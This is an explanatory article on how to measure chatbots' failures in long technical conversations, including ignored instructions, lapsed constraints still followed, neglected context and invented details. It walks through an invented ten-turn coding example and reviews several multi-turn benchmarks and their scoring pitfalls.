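# Measuring how often chatbots ignore instructions or invent details in long technical conversations

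## What counts as an ignored instruction, neglected context or an invented detail

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages using a large language model, software that has learned from a great deal of writing to continue whatever text it receives. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to write and repair code, configure servers and look up how a software library works, and a single job can take dozens of messages. *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) lists made-up sources and a tendency to lose track of instructions in long conversations among the chatbot's main weaknesses. Anyone measuring how often these problems occur must first define "ignoring" an instruction, which covers several different failures, and decide what to count, since that choice affects the result.

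### The text behind each reply

A language model retains nothing of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request, and OpenAI describes its own requests in much the same way. Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers. This saves the developer from resending it, but the earlier text still goes into the model as input, and OpenAI bills for it each time. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so at turn 10 the model receives nine complete turns and the tenth user message. The model need not have written the earlier replies itself, because Anthropic lets developers write them by hand, which is convenient for testing.

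The context window limits how long this text can grow. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) that a single request can use, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for several Claude models and puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages. Even a fifty-turn technical conversation fits easily within these limits, unless the user pastes in large files or logs.

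A model may not use text even when it fits in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Near the limit, some chat applications also drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. An instruction from turn 1 may then be missing from the text the model receives, and a tester who sees only the chat screen may not know it.

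Instructions also come from more than one party. An application's developer usually writes a system message, which precedes the conversation and which the user may never see, and the user then gives further instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" means text returned by something like a web search. (OpenAI separates its own system-level rules from the developer's, while in Anthropic's interface the developer writes the system message.) In OpenAI's example, the developer has told a maths tutor model to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks for just the answer to a quadratic equation. The correct reply starts the factoring and leaves the last step to the user. A scorer who looked only at the user's messages would mark that reply as disobedient.

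### Four failures

A constraint is an instruction that limits the content or format of replies, and it can hold for many turns. It is in force at a given turn if someone entitled to give it has done so and nobody has since withdrawn, replaced or suspended it. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) divides the constraints at turn t into A_t, the set still in force, and I_t, the set that has lapsed. The reply should satisfy every constraint in A_t and no longer reflect any in I_t.

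An *omission* is a reply that breaks an instruction in A_t. *Residue* is a reply that still follows an instruction the user has withdrawn or replaced, and which is therefore in I_t. Yang argues that most earlier tests add constraints but never remove any, so I_t stays empty. A score that checks only A_t can give full marks to a reply that still follows a cancelled instruction.

*Context neglect* means ignoring a fact or decision the user has mentioned, such as which database the project uses or which file layout the team settled on. Ignoring an instruction counts as omission. The same faulty reply can fall into either category depending on how the user phrased the request. Code that fails on Python 3.9 would be context neglect if the user had said "I run Python 3.9", but an omission if the user had said "write only code that runs on Python 3.9". Neither label is more correct, but testers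 have to choose how to label such cases before scoring begins, or two scorers will label the same reply differently.

An *invented detail* is a specific claim, source, package, function or argument that nothing supports. Researchers call it a hallucination, and the word is now in ordinary use. For example, City Tech's library guide *What are Chat GPT's Limitations?* applies it to sources that do not exist or are mislabeled. A model can also invent details about the conversation itself. Yang counts it as a hallucination when a model attributes to the user a constraint they never gave or a withdrawal they never made.

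### A ten-turn illustration

In the following invented example, a user is building a script that reads a shop's orders from files in JSON, a common text format for data. Every reply contains exactly one block of code, and no system message is relevant to the task. In the third column, "library" stands for the rule that the code may use only Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language. "Summary" stands for a one-line summary at the end of the reply, and "comment" stands for a comment naming the file at the top of each code block.

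| Turn | What the user writes | In force | What goes wrong in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs Python 3.9; wants a script to read the orders, with the standard library only and a one-line summary at the end of every reply | library, summary | nothing |
| 2 | Wants totals for each customer | library, summary | nothing |
| 3 | Wants sales, refunds and exchanges handled separately | library, summary | uses a match statement, which needs Python 3.10: context neglect |
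| 4 | Wants each code block to open with a comment naming its file; also wants error messages | library, summary, comment | nothing |
| 5 | Wants a test for the refunds | library, summary, comment | no file comment: omission |
| 6 | Withdraws the summary; wants dates in another format | library, comment | nothing |
| 7 | Wants an option to choose the folder | library, comment | still ends with a summary: residue |
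| 8 | Allows pandas, an outside package for tables of data, for this reply only | comment | nothing |
| 9 | Wants a monthly report | library, comment | uses pandas again: omission |
| 10 | Wants to load a settings file that has comments in it | library, comment | passes json.loads an argument that does not exist: invented detail |

The match statement at turn 3 conflicts with the Python version the user gave two turns earlier, so it counts as neglected context. *PEP 622* (Bucher, Moisset and colleagues, 2020) proposed the statement for Python 3.10, and on the user's older version the script stops with a syntax error before it runs any code. The statement isn't an invented detail, because it is a real part of the language, and no instruction forbids it.

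Whether turn 9 counts as an ignored instruction depends on how the scorer reads the permission at turn 8. Yang distinguishes a "just this once" exception from a withdrawal. The exception suspends the original rule for a limited time, after which it applies again. The standard-library rule is therefore back in force at turn 9, and using pandas breaks it. A scorer who had recorded turn 8 as a permanent change would find no violation.

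Suppose that at turn 10 the reply calls json.loads, the standard Python function for reading JSON text, with an argument called allow_comments. The name is plausible, given what the user wants, but no version of the function has ever accepted it, and the call fails. The case would be less clear if the argument were "encoding". Python-checkins' *bpo-33461*, a message that records a change to Python's code and documentation, shows that json.loads once accepted "encoding", had ignored it since version 3.1, and was due to lose it in 3.9. A checker using the wrong edition of the manual would mark it correct. The natural label for "encoding" is context neglect, because an invented argument must never have existed, whereas this one did exist but is unusable in the user's version.

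Instruction-following and reliability need separate scores because the code at turn 5 may well run perfectly even if it ignores an instruction, while the code at turn 10 follows every instruction in force but crashes.

Real complaints are usually harder to classify. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, describes an assistant that, even after clear corrections, ignores the latest instruction, goes back to earlier readings of the task, adds its own assumptions and repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. Going back to an earlier reading sounds like residue, and a repeated mistake could be an omission or context neglect, but the post includes no transcript, so nobody else can check. The poster proposes that the latest user instruction should override all prior context. Taken literally, that rule would have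 cancelled the file comment at turn 5, when the user only asked for a test. The user wants later instructions to replace the earlier ones they contradict and leave the rest in place. The post also doesn't include the number of replies that went well, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### How often, out of what

The same ten replies in the illustration yield quite different rates. The standard-library rule applies at nine turns, the summary at five and the file comment at seven, giving 21 chances to break a constraint. Invented details are more naturally counted by claim; suppose the ten replies name 50 modules, functions and arguments between them.

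| Unit | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (invented details) | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Constraint (omissions) | 2 | 21 | 9.5% |
| Reply (omissions) | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Reply (any of the four failures) | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Conversation (any of the four failures) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

One could truthfully report that this chatbot follows more than 90% of its constraints, or that half its replies contain a fault. A sentence such as "the model ignores instructions 10% of the time" has no meaning until the writer specifies whether the percentage counts constraints or replies.

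The same spread appears in published results. *SysBench* (2024), a test of how well models follow system messages, defines three scores. The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints that the replies satisfy. The instruction satisfaction rate is the share of replies that satisfy all the constraints relevant to them (an "instruction" here means a whole user message). The session stability rate is the share of a session's turns that come before the first error. Yang reports all three for one model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 86.19% by constraint, 73.68% by reply and 50.40% by session over five-turn sessions. A session that first goes wrong at turn 4 still scores 60%, so the last figure does not mean that half the sessions were free of error. In the illustration, counting only omissions, the first error comes at turn 5, so the conversation would score 40% even though eight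 of its ten replies satisfy every constraint in force.

Even when a model's quality stays the same, its failure rate by reply rises with the number of constraints, and its failure rate by conversation rises with the number of turns. Suppose a model breaks any given constraint 5% of the time, independently of other breaks. With one constraint in force, 95% of replies are clean; with three, about 86% are (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With one constraint, about 40% of ten-turn conversations and 92% of fifty-turn conversations contain at least one broken constraint, though the model is no worse at turn 50 than at turn 1. Real failures tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but a rate by reply needs the number of constraints beside it, and a rate by conversation also needs the number of turns.

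The choice of unit mattered less in early tests of instruction following because they involved hardly any conversation. IFEval (2023) checks constraints within a single request, and MT-Bench (2023) adds one follow-up message. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, scored GPT-3.5-turbo on MT-Bench twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the latest message. The average was 7.94 both times, and the second-round scores were 7.81 and 7.80 respectively. A test can measure very little about neglected context if a model does as well without the first message as with it.

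Recent tests run much longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of 50 turns and counted a reply as successful only if it satisfied every constraint active at that turn. In the simplest setting, the user gives one constraint at turn 1 and never changes it. Across eleven models, most with openly downloadable weights and none among today's strongest, the share of successful replies fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The fall cannot be due to constraints piling up, because each conversation had only one.

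## Building the test conversations

The 26% fall that Canaverde and colleagues measured depends on the conversations they built as well as the models they tested. A different user might have produced a steeper fall or none. To supply the user's half of a 50-turn conversation, testers take it from recorded sessions, have people write it, send a fixed script, or let a second language model play the user.

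### Where the user's messages come from

Recorded sessions contain people's real requests, including the half-finished ones and changes of mind that a test writer would leave out. They are hard to reuse on a new model because, as Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain in *SWE-WhatIf*, each user message responds to what the recorded assistant had just done. A complaint that the assistant committed a change too early makes no sense if the new assistant waited. A tester can avoid this mismatch by supplying the recorded history up to some turn and scoring only the next reply, but then the model continues from another model's work and never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes. Public recordings also include only people who chose to publish their sessions. Kim and colleagues note that SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, mostly includes early adopters working on open-source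 code.

Writing test conversations by hand lets the writer control where each piece of information appears. For example, a writer can state the Python version at turn 1 and make it matter only at turn 7. But the work is slow, and writers who know what they are testing tend to write cases designed to make the model fail. The finished set then measures how models handle such cases, but not how often ordinary users run into them.

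A fixed script sends the same user messages to every model in the same order, while each model writes its own replies. Every model therefore receives a given constraint at the same turn, which makes the models easy to compare. But the scripted messages don't respond to the replies, so a script may thank a model for code that crashes. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, add that such scripts take a lot of labour to write and that models eventually do so well on a fixed set that their scores no longer distinguish them.

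A simulated user reads the replies and answers them, so the conversation can develop as a real one might. But the tester has less control. No two models get quite the same conversation, so a difference in their scores may come from the simulated user. Jia and colleagues warn that two language models talking to each other can stray from the intended conversation, and that models tend to favour text from their own family.

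### Dependent turns, and two measures of length

A conversation tests more than a series of unrelated questions would only if a later request needs something from an earlier turn, and it tests most when the request doesn't mention that need. In one example from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. The test writers avoided final questions that ask directly whether she has an allergy, because a model could answer those by finding the fact, without having to identify it as relevant to a different request. A tester can check for dependence by deleting the earlier turns and running the last one again, as Han did with MT-Bench.

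Dependent turns also let errors accumulate, since the code at turn 4 builds on the code from turn 3. This makes a fall in the score harder to explain. On Multi-IF, a three-turn test of instruction following, the best model's score dropped from 87.7% to 70.7%, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026). *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a crisis, found a smaller gap between single-turn and multi-turn tasks (0.742 against 0.685) and lists three possible causes. The multi-turn tasks may be harder, their scoring criteria may be more demanding, and the final reply follows text that the model wrote earlier. Attributing a lower score to the length of the conversation requires holding the task and the criteria constant, for example by putting the same final request into a short conversation.

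Conversation length can be measured in turns or tokens. More turns give the user more chances to add, change or withdraw something, and more tokens mean more text for the model to search for it. A five-turn conversation with a 500-page log pasted into it has about 200,000 tokens, while fifty turns of 400 tokens each total 20,000. MultiChallenge conversations average five turns and about 1,232 words. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no visible trend in scores as the number of turns rose, and suggest that the difficulty lies in the reasoning the context requires. That is plausible for conversations this short, but the results don't show what happens at turn 50.

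The number of turns and the length of the text diverge further when the chatbot is a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands before it replies. In *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single turn can contain up to 250 commands. When the history passes 300,000 characters, the software around the model deletes the oldest exchanges until less than 150,000 remain. It always keeps the user's messages, including any constraints in them, but it may delete the contents of a file that the agent read twenty turns ago. A tester can separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more text by running the same turns twice, once unchanged and once with long irrelevant material pasted in.

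### Conversations selected because models fail them

MultiChallenge consists of 273 conversations of at most ten turns. Each ends with a user message, and only the reply to that message counts. There are four categories:

- Instruction retention (69 conversations): the user gives an instruction at turn 1, says that it holds throughout, and never contradicts it. A failure is an omission.
- Inference memory (113): the last request depends on a fact the user mentioned earlier, like the nut allergy. A failure is context neglect.
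- Reliable versioned editing (41): the user revises a document several times and then refers to an older version, such as the schedule before a workshop's ending time changed. The model has to identify that version, copy it faithfully and edit it.
- Self-coherence (50): the user says something at odds with the model's earlier reply, and the model should notice. In one conversation the assistant has explained that registering an e-reader comes after connecting it to wifi, and the user later assumes that only choosing a book remains.

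Language models wrote the first drafts. A planner devised a strategy for making an assistant fail in one of the four ways, a simulated user carried it out, and a model drawn at random from a pool of six played the assistant. The planner adjusted the strategy after every turn and stopped once the assistant failed. The system discarded conversations that reached the turn limit without a failure. Human annotators then edited each draft, changing about a quarter of the text. Editing took an average of 73.6 minutes, compared with 154.4 minutes to write a conversation from scratch. They accepted a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it.

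The annotator also wrote a yes-or-no question that a scorer could answer from the last reply alone, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. With these questions, a model judge (a language model used as the scorer) agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. When the judge received the whole conversation and general criteria, it agreed with them about 37% of the time.

At the benchmark's launch in January 2025, human raters scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 41.4%, o1-preview at 37.2% and GPT-4o at 12.5%. The preprint dates the Claude model to June 2024, while the published version of *MultiChallenge* (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2024. The scores were low partly because of how the conversations were selected. If each conversation is one that at least three of six models failed, those six cannot average more than 50% on the replies used for selection,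 however good they are. So 41.4% does not mean that Claude failed most ordinary conversations. The figure is also a plain average of the four category scores, which gives the 41 editing conversations as much weight as the 113 on memory.

Models have since improved a great deal. In early 2026 Scale Labs, which maintains the test, adopted a new judge and revised 54 of the conversations to remove ambiguities. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) then ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.67%. Models were still weakest at versioned editing, where they averaged about 38.5% and the best reached 57.50%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96% on inference memory. By October 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 81.95% (±4.16), ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70% (±5.30) and Muse Spark with 75.52% (±4.05). Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page ranks one model above another only when their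 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so these three are tied. The new judge and the revisions rule out an exact comparison with 2025, but the rise from 41% to 82% is too large to be explained by changes to one conversation in five.

### Conversations that last until patience runs out

EvolIF, the test that Jia and colleagues built, scores every reply and sets no fixed length for conversations. A program tracks the topics raised so far, the current instruction for each topic, and the individual constraints in that instruction. At each turn, it continues the topic, opens a new one or returns to an old one, and then adds, changes or removes constraints. A language model writes the user's message in one of 500 user styles, and automatic checkers confirm that the message conveys the topic and constraints correctly. The constraints fall into 12 groups, and the program never draws two from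 the same group for one topic, so the user can't ask for exactly three bullet points and exactly five at once.

Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a four-turn sequence. The user first asks for a guide to reviewing books and wants the guide to open with a quotation. At turn 2, the user adds that it must have exactly three bullet points. At turn 3, the user switches to a video game and asks for Markdown, a simple way of marking up text. At turn 4, the user returns to the book guide and changes the three points to five. The correct reply opens with a quotation and has five points. The Markdown rule doesn't apply because it belongs to the other topic. A reply with three points would be residue. Since the program holds the records, nobody has to work out from the transcript which constraints apply.

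The simulated user starts with a patience of 3. A reply that breaks any constraint removes one point, and a fully correct reply restores all three. The conversation ends when patience reaches zero, which takes three failures in a row. The user's messages follow the program's records, so EvolIF is in effect a very long script, and the replies determine only when it stops. Jia and colleagues found no established value for patience and treat 3 as a practical setting that testers can change.

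They report several measures for 150 conversations and ten models, all from 2025. *Endurance* covers how long a conversation lasts and how much of it goes well. GPT-5 averaged 19.32 turns, of which 14.09 were fully correct, and its longest unbroken run of correct replies averaged 8.80. *Recovery* is the share of failures followed immediately by a fully correct reply. *Stability* is the share of a conversation's replies that satisfy every constraint, averaged over conversations. It differs from SysBench's session stability rate. GPT-5 had the highest stability at 66.40%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 60.81%, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest at 38.56%. Pooling all of GPT-5's replies gives a higher figure, 72.91%, because conversations that go well last longer and contribute more replies, whereas stability gives each conversation equal weight.

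### Simulated programmers

EvolIF takes its topics from IFEval, and most of its constraints concern wording and format. Programmers care whether software works, so SWE-Journey gives a coding agent an existing software project and a simulated user with a long list of requests. Its 30 tasks are divided into 594 subtasks, each building on the code before it, and the reference solution to a task changes an average of 768 lines in ten files. Language models planned the tasks and wrote the reference code and the tests. The agent passes a feature test if something that didn't work before now works.

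The simulated user knows the whole list but reveals it gradually, following one of four personas that Deng and colleagues derived from SWE-chat. It can look at the code and run hidden tests, and it keeps a confidence score that starts at 50 and changes by at most 10 points per turn. If the score reaches zero, the user gives up, as a real user might switch to another product. The session also ends when the user has marked every subtask as done or failed, or when there have been three times as many turns as subtasks. The following figures are averages over thirteen models.

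| Simulated user | Behaviour | Turns per session | Feature tests passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | describes symptoms, changes the goal midway, checks nothing | 13.56 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | brief requests, stable goal, checks nothing | 7.83 | 30.5% |
| New developer | directs each step, changes the goal midway, makes single checks | 25.84 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | agrees the scope first, tests systematically | 25.92 | 78.5% |

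The new developer's and the architect's sessions are almost equally long, yet the agents pass more than twice as many tests for the architect. The agents can evidently build most of the features. Interaction can help or hurt, depending on the user. When Deng and colleagues gave eleven of the models every requirement in one long message, with no user, these models passed 60.3% of the feature tests, compared with 75.9% for the architect and between 21.8% and 34.1% for the other three personas. The personas differ in knowledge and feedback as well as clarity, so the experiment does not show that vague requests alone cause the gap.

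The 23.0% success rate is also for a simulated non-coder, and doesn't measure how often real people who can't program succeed. Only 27 of the SWE-chat sessions behind the personas came from non-coders, and in those sessions a stable goal was 3.48 times as common as in the collection overall. Deng and colleagues nevertheless gave their non-coder a changing goal, because a stable one would have made the persona too similar to the product manager. They say that the personas are meant to cover different situations and don't reproduce the behaviour of real groups. To check realism, they compared ratings of simulated and real conversations on a five-point scale, and both scored highly for natural language and for building on what came before. But the system had already rewritten simulated messages that scored badly on those qualities, so high ratings were to be expected.

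SWE-WhatIf bases each simulated user on one real person. From each of 89 recorded coding sessions, Kim and colleagues' system extracts what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the user to raise it. The session is then replayed with a new agent. After each of the agent's turns, a language model judges which wishes the agent has met and which have become relevant, and writes the next message in the recorded user's style. In one recording, a user asked for a small change to a command-line tool, had it reviewed, and then asked for a hint message because the review suggested one. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the new agent's review suggested it, but never did in a replay where the review made no such suggestion.

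Kim and colleagues checked these simulated users against real ones. They first gave the simulator a recorded conversation up to some point and had a model judge compare its next message with the real one. Similarity averaged 53.2 out of 100, and 44.9 when the simulator had to write three messages in succession. The closest competitor scored 51.3 and 40.4, even though its prompt included the user's actual later messages. Next, they ran each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The second agent should score better with a faithful simulated user, and it did in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For three competing simulators, the figure was between 50.6% and 55.6%, too close to chance to show that they could tell the agents apart.

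For the third check, sixteen users of coding agents read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five said the simulated user was wordier or more formal than they are, and three said it kept insisting when they would have let the matter drop. Each of these replays ran for at most three turns, so the ratings are weak evidence of how closely the simulated user would resemble the real one over thirty. In 52.2% of the longer replays, the simulated user asked at least once for work that the real user had never requested. These extra requests give the agent more chances to fail, and testers may count some of those failures against it.

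Differences between users can also change which model ranks first. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models, and GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed, but Claude Opus 5.5 did when it was brief.

### What a stopping rule does to the failure rate

A test that ends conversations early changes which conversations remain, although it looks realistic because real users leave when a chatbot keeps failing. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 conversations with one model and ends each at its first failure. At every turn, the model has a 20% chance of failing in the half with hard tasks and a 2% chance in the half with easy ones.

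| Turn | Hard conversations still running | Easy conversations still running | Failures at this turn | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 110 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 50 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 22 | 4.5% |

The model is exactly as reliable at turn 10 as at turn 1, but the failure rate falls by more than half because the hard conversations have dropped out. If the tester had kept all 1,000 conversations going, the rate would have stayed at 11%. The same effect can hide real drift. If the model became twice as bad at turn 10, failing 40% of the time on hard tasks and 4% on easy ones, the measured rate would be 9%, still below the 11% at turn 1.

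EvolIF's patience of 3 removes conversations more slowly, but it too removes the difficult ones first. The rule also affects the results. Jia and colleagues found that the number of surviving conversations dropped most steeply around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and they interpret both drops as limits on the models' ability to keep track of topics and constraints. But no conversation can end before its third failure, so the first drop comes just when failing conversations can first end. Recovery was below 30% for all ten models, but every conversation that exhausts the user's patience ends with three failures, two of which automatically count as failed recoveries. Patience also affects the measured gap between models. GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick, measured in turns' worth of satisfied constraints, was 5.01 with a patience of 1 and 11.90 with a patience of 3.

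In SWE-Journey, the product manager's sessions were the shortest, yet the agents were still failing about 70% of the feature tests when those sessions ended. A short session therefore doesn't show that the agent succeeded, because the user may have accepted unfinished work or given up. SWE-WhatIf has a related problem in its main score, which multiplies the percentage of goals met by (real messages + 1)/(simulated messages + 1), where both counts exclude the opening request. The formula rewards agents that need less steering, but it can also raise the score when the simulated user gives up, since that user abandons a wish after four agent turns without progress and so sends fewer messages. If the real user sent nine messages, a replay that meets half the goals and ends after four messages scores 50 × 10/5 = 100, while a replay that meets 90% of the goals in nine messages scores 90.

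Testers who want to measure drift should run every conversation to the same turn, as in SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, even though later replies will then follow earlier failures. If they end some conversations early to imitate users who leave, they need to report how many are still running at each turn alongside the failure rate.

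## Scoring each reply against the instructions in force

To score a conversation, the tester lists the constraints, records which apply at each turn, chooses a way to check each one, scores the replies, and then combines the scores into rates. A mistake in the record of which constraints apply carries through to the scores and rates. For example, a scorer who misses the message at turn 8 that allows an outside package will wrongly mark the reply that uses it as a violation, however good the checks are.

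### Listing the constraints and tracking their status

Each item on the list should be a single requirement. "Use only the standard library and end with a one-line summary" contains two constraints, since a reply can satisfy one and break the other. StateIF, the system Yang built to follow instructions through a conversation, stores who gave each constraint, the turn at which it first appeared, and how long it should last: the whole conversation, one turn, a set number of turns, or as long as some condition holds. It also stores each constraint's status, which seven kinds of action can affect. The examples in this table are invented.

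| Action | Example | What happens to the status |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "End every reply with a summary" | the new constraint becomes active |
| Override | "Make the summary two lines instead" | the old version becomes superseded, the new one active |
| Revoke | "You can stop writing the summary" | the constraint becomes revoked |
| Except | "Use pandas, just this once" | the rule becomes superseded, then active again when the exception expires |
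| Conditional | "If the code deletes files, add a warning" | the constraint is dormant, and active only while the condition holds |
| Reaffirm | "Remember, standard library only" | nothing changes |
| Expire | the three replies the rule was meant for are over | the constraint becomes expired |

A sixth status, conflict, marks the overridden instruction when two parties disagree, such as when a user tries to cancel a rule in the system message.

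The active constraints make up A_t, and the superseded, revoked and expired ones make up I_t. Neither set includes dormant constraints, which don't apply yet, or conflicting ones, because a reply that follows the losing side of a conflict has usually broken the winning side already. In Yang's data, 78.6% of the losing constraints were incompatible with an active one, so counting them as residue would penalise the same error twice.

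In Yang's simulated 30-turn conversations, a language model updates each instruction's status after every user message, then checks for mistakes, such as a one-time exception recorded as a permanent change. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program that first lists the constraints to add, amend and withdraw, then writes the user's messages from that list. The correct statuses therefore follow from the list. Recordings of real sessions have no such list, so a person or a model has to infer the statuses from what the user wrote.

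### Checking by program or by model judge

A program can check the standard-library rule from the ten-turn illustration by comparing the import lines with a list of Python's own modules. It can check the file comment by looking at the first line of each code block. It can also confirm that one line of text follows the code, but a model judge or a person has to decide whether that line is a summary. Yang similarly uses code to check format, length, keywords and language, and a model judge to grade style, tone and content on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

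Program checks give the same result every time, but they can fail a reply for the wrong reason. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, compared program checks of Python code with human ratings of 762 samples. The two methods agreed on all 713 samples that the program could parse. The other 49 had faulty formatting around the code, so the program recorded them as failures, but the raters often judged that the code complied.

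A judge's errors accumulate over a long list of constraints. Yang found that in turns with 18 lapsed constraints, the judge's mistakes alone would have ruled out 77.8% of replies. If the errors are independent, an error rate of 8% per constraint is enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.92^18 = 0.78). Yang therefore counts a lapsed constraint as still followed only if the judge scores it at least 0.75, because most of the judge's mistakes are scores of 0.25 or 0.5.

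StateIF then gives each reply a single score:

score = (mean adherence to the constraints in force) − 0.2 × (share of lapsed constraints still followed)

Yang uses this score to pick the best of five candidate replies as training material, and accepts only replies that score above 0.95. The penalty for residue is small so that following one lapsed constraint doesn't outweigh everything the reply got right. This penalty makes the score less suitable for comparing chatbots, because the weight of residue relative to omission depends on how many constraints there are. With one lapsed constraint, residue lowers the score by 0.2. One omission lowers it by 0.5 when two constraints are in force, but by only 0.1 when there are ten. A tester who wants failure rates should report omission and residue separately.

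### Why a withdrawn prohibition leaves nothing to score

If the user forbids the word "simply" and later lifts the ban, and the next reply doesn't contain the word, a scorer can't tell whether the model is still following the old rule or the reply just didn't need the word. A withdrawn requirement to add something is easier to score, because the unwanted addition, such as a one-line summary at the end, is visible in the reply.

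Yang leaves pure prohibitions out of the residue count, which removes 37.8% of all lapsed entries. A language model identifies them, because searching for words like "not" and "never" misclassifies too many constraints. Of the constraints with a negation word, 60.2% also require something visible, as "don't write paragraphs, use a table" does. Some prohibitions contain no negation word, such as "standard library only", which bans outside packages. If the user had permanently lifted that ban at turn 8, a later script without pandas would not show whether the chatbot was still following it.

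Varshney and Yadav instead measure how often each rule is satisfied by accident, using replies to the same tasks with no constraints. These replies avoided a forbidden word about 94% of the time, but satisfied each of the other rules, including a ban on commas, less than 5% of the time. Varshney and Yadav count residue only for rules with an accidental rate of 10% or less, so they include a withdrawn comma ban, which Yang's method would drop. Measuring is the better method when the tester can collect the extra replies, because the accidental rate matters and the rule's phrasing does not. Neither method measures residue for the rules it excludes.

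Prohibitions still in force have a milder form of the same defect. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) ran their test without the instruction. Between 58% and 65% of replies still complied with the rules they class as security and alignment, most of which forbid a word or a letter. For style rules, such as starting with a given word, the figure was 2% to 6%. A score of 60% on "never use the word 'hate'" may therefore mean that the instruction had no effect.

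When a user replaces a constraint, Yang also exempts replies that satisfy both the old and new versions. If the user changes "at most 500 words" to "at most 800 words", a 400-word reply satisfies both, so it doesn't count as residue.

Zhu measured residue in code with a requirement that a model is unlikely to meet by accident. The user tells the model to define several extra, empty functions with given names, such as audit_log, and later withdraws one of these requirements. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases when there had been two such requirements, 23.8% when there had been five and 40.3% when there had been eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 cases each.

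Residue also differs from omission in how it changes over a conversation. In Zhu's test, it appeared in 23.3% of cases at the turn when the instruction was withdrawn and didn't increase afterwards. Varshney and Yadav found that Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, satisfied 88.7% of the constraints in force at the first turn but 65.3% at the eighth, while residue stayed between 9% and 13% throughout. A single failure rate that combined the two would hide this difference. Zhu's scripts contain only user messages and ask for one program at the end, so the model had never written the unwanted function. In an ordinary conversation, the earlier replies would contain it, which could make the model more likely to keep including it.

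### The ten-turn conversation, scored

In the illustration, the one-line summary is the only lapsed constraint a scorer can check for residue. The library rule also lapses, for turn 8 only, but it can't be checked this way because it is a prohibition.

| Turn | Constraints in force satisfied | Lapsed constraints still followed | StateIF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 9 of 9 | none has lapsed | 1.00 each |
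| 5 | 2 of 3 | none has lapsed | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1.00 |

Adherence is 100% minus the omission rates given earlier, which makes it 90.5% by constraint (19 of 21) and 80% by reply. Residue appears in one of the five turns from the withdrawal onwards (20%). Seven replies have neither omissions nor residue.

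Permission to use pandas expired after turn 8, so a reply that uses it again in turn 9 both breaks the library rule (an omission) and follows an expired exception (residue). Both faults come from the same import line, so it counts once, as an omission. Counting it as residue too would lower the score from 0.50 to 0.40 and raise the number of failures, even though the reply contains no further fault.

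Turns 3 and 10 get full marks, although both scripts fail, because neither reply breaks an instruction.

### How several constraints compound

If a model breaks each constraint 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, a ten-turn conversation with three constraints per turn gives it thirty chances to fail. Only 21% of such conversations (0.95 to the power of 30) would contain no omission.

Low scores on demanding tests often result from counting a reply as a success only if it follows every instruction. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of instructions about code, most advanced models scored below 50 out of 100 when they had to follow all of three or more instructions. A model that follows each of three independent instructions 79% of the time would score 49. Even the best models scored below 90 on a single instruction, so scores could be expected to fall steeply as instructions were added.

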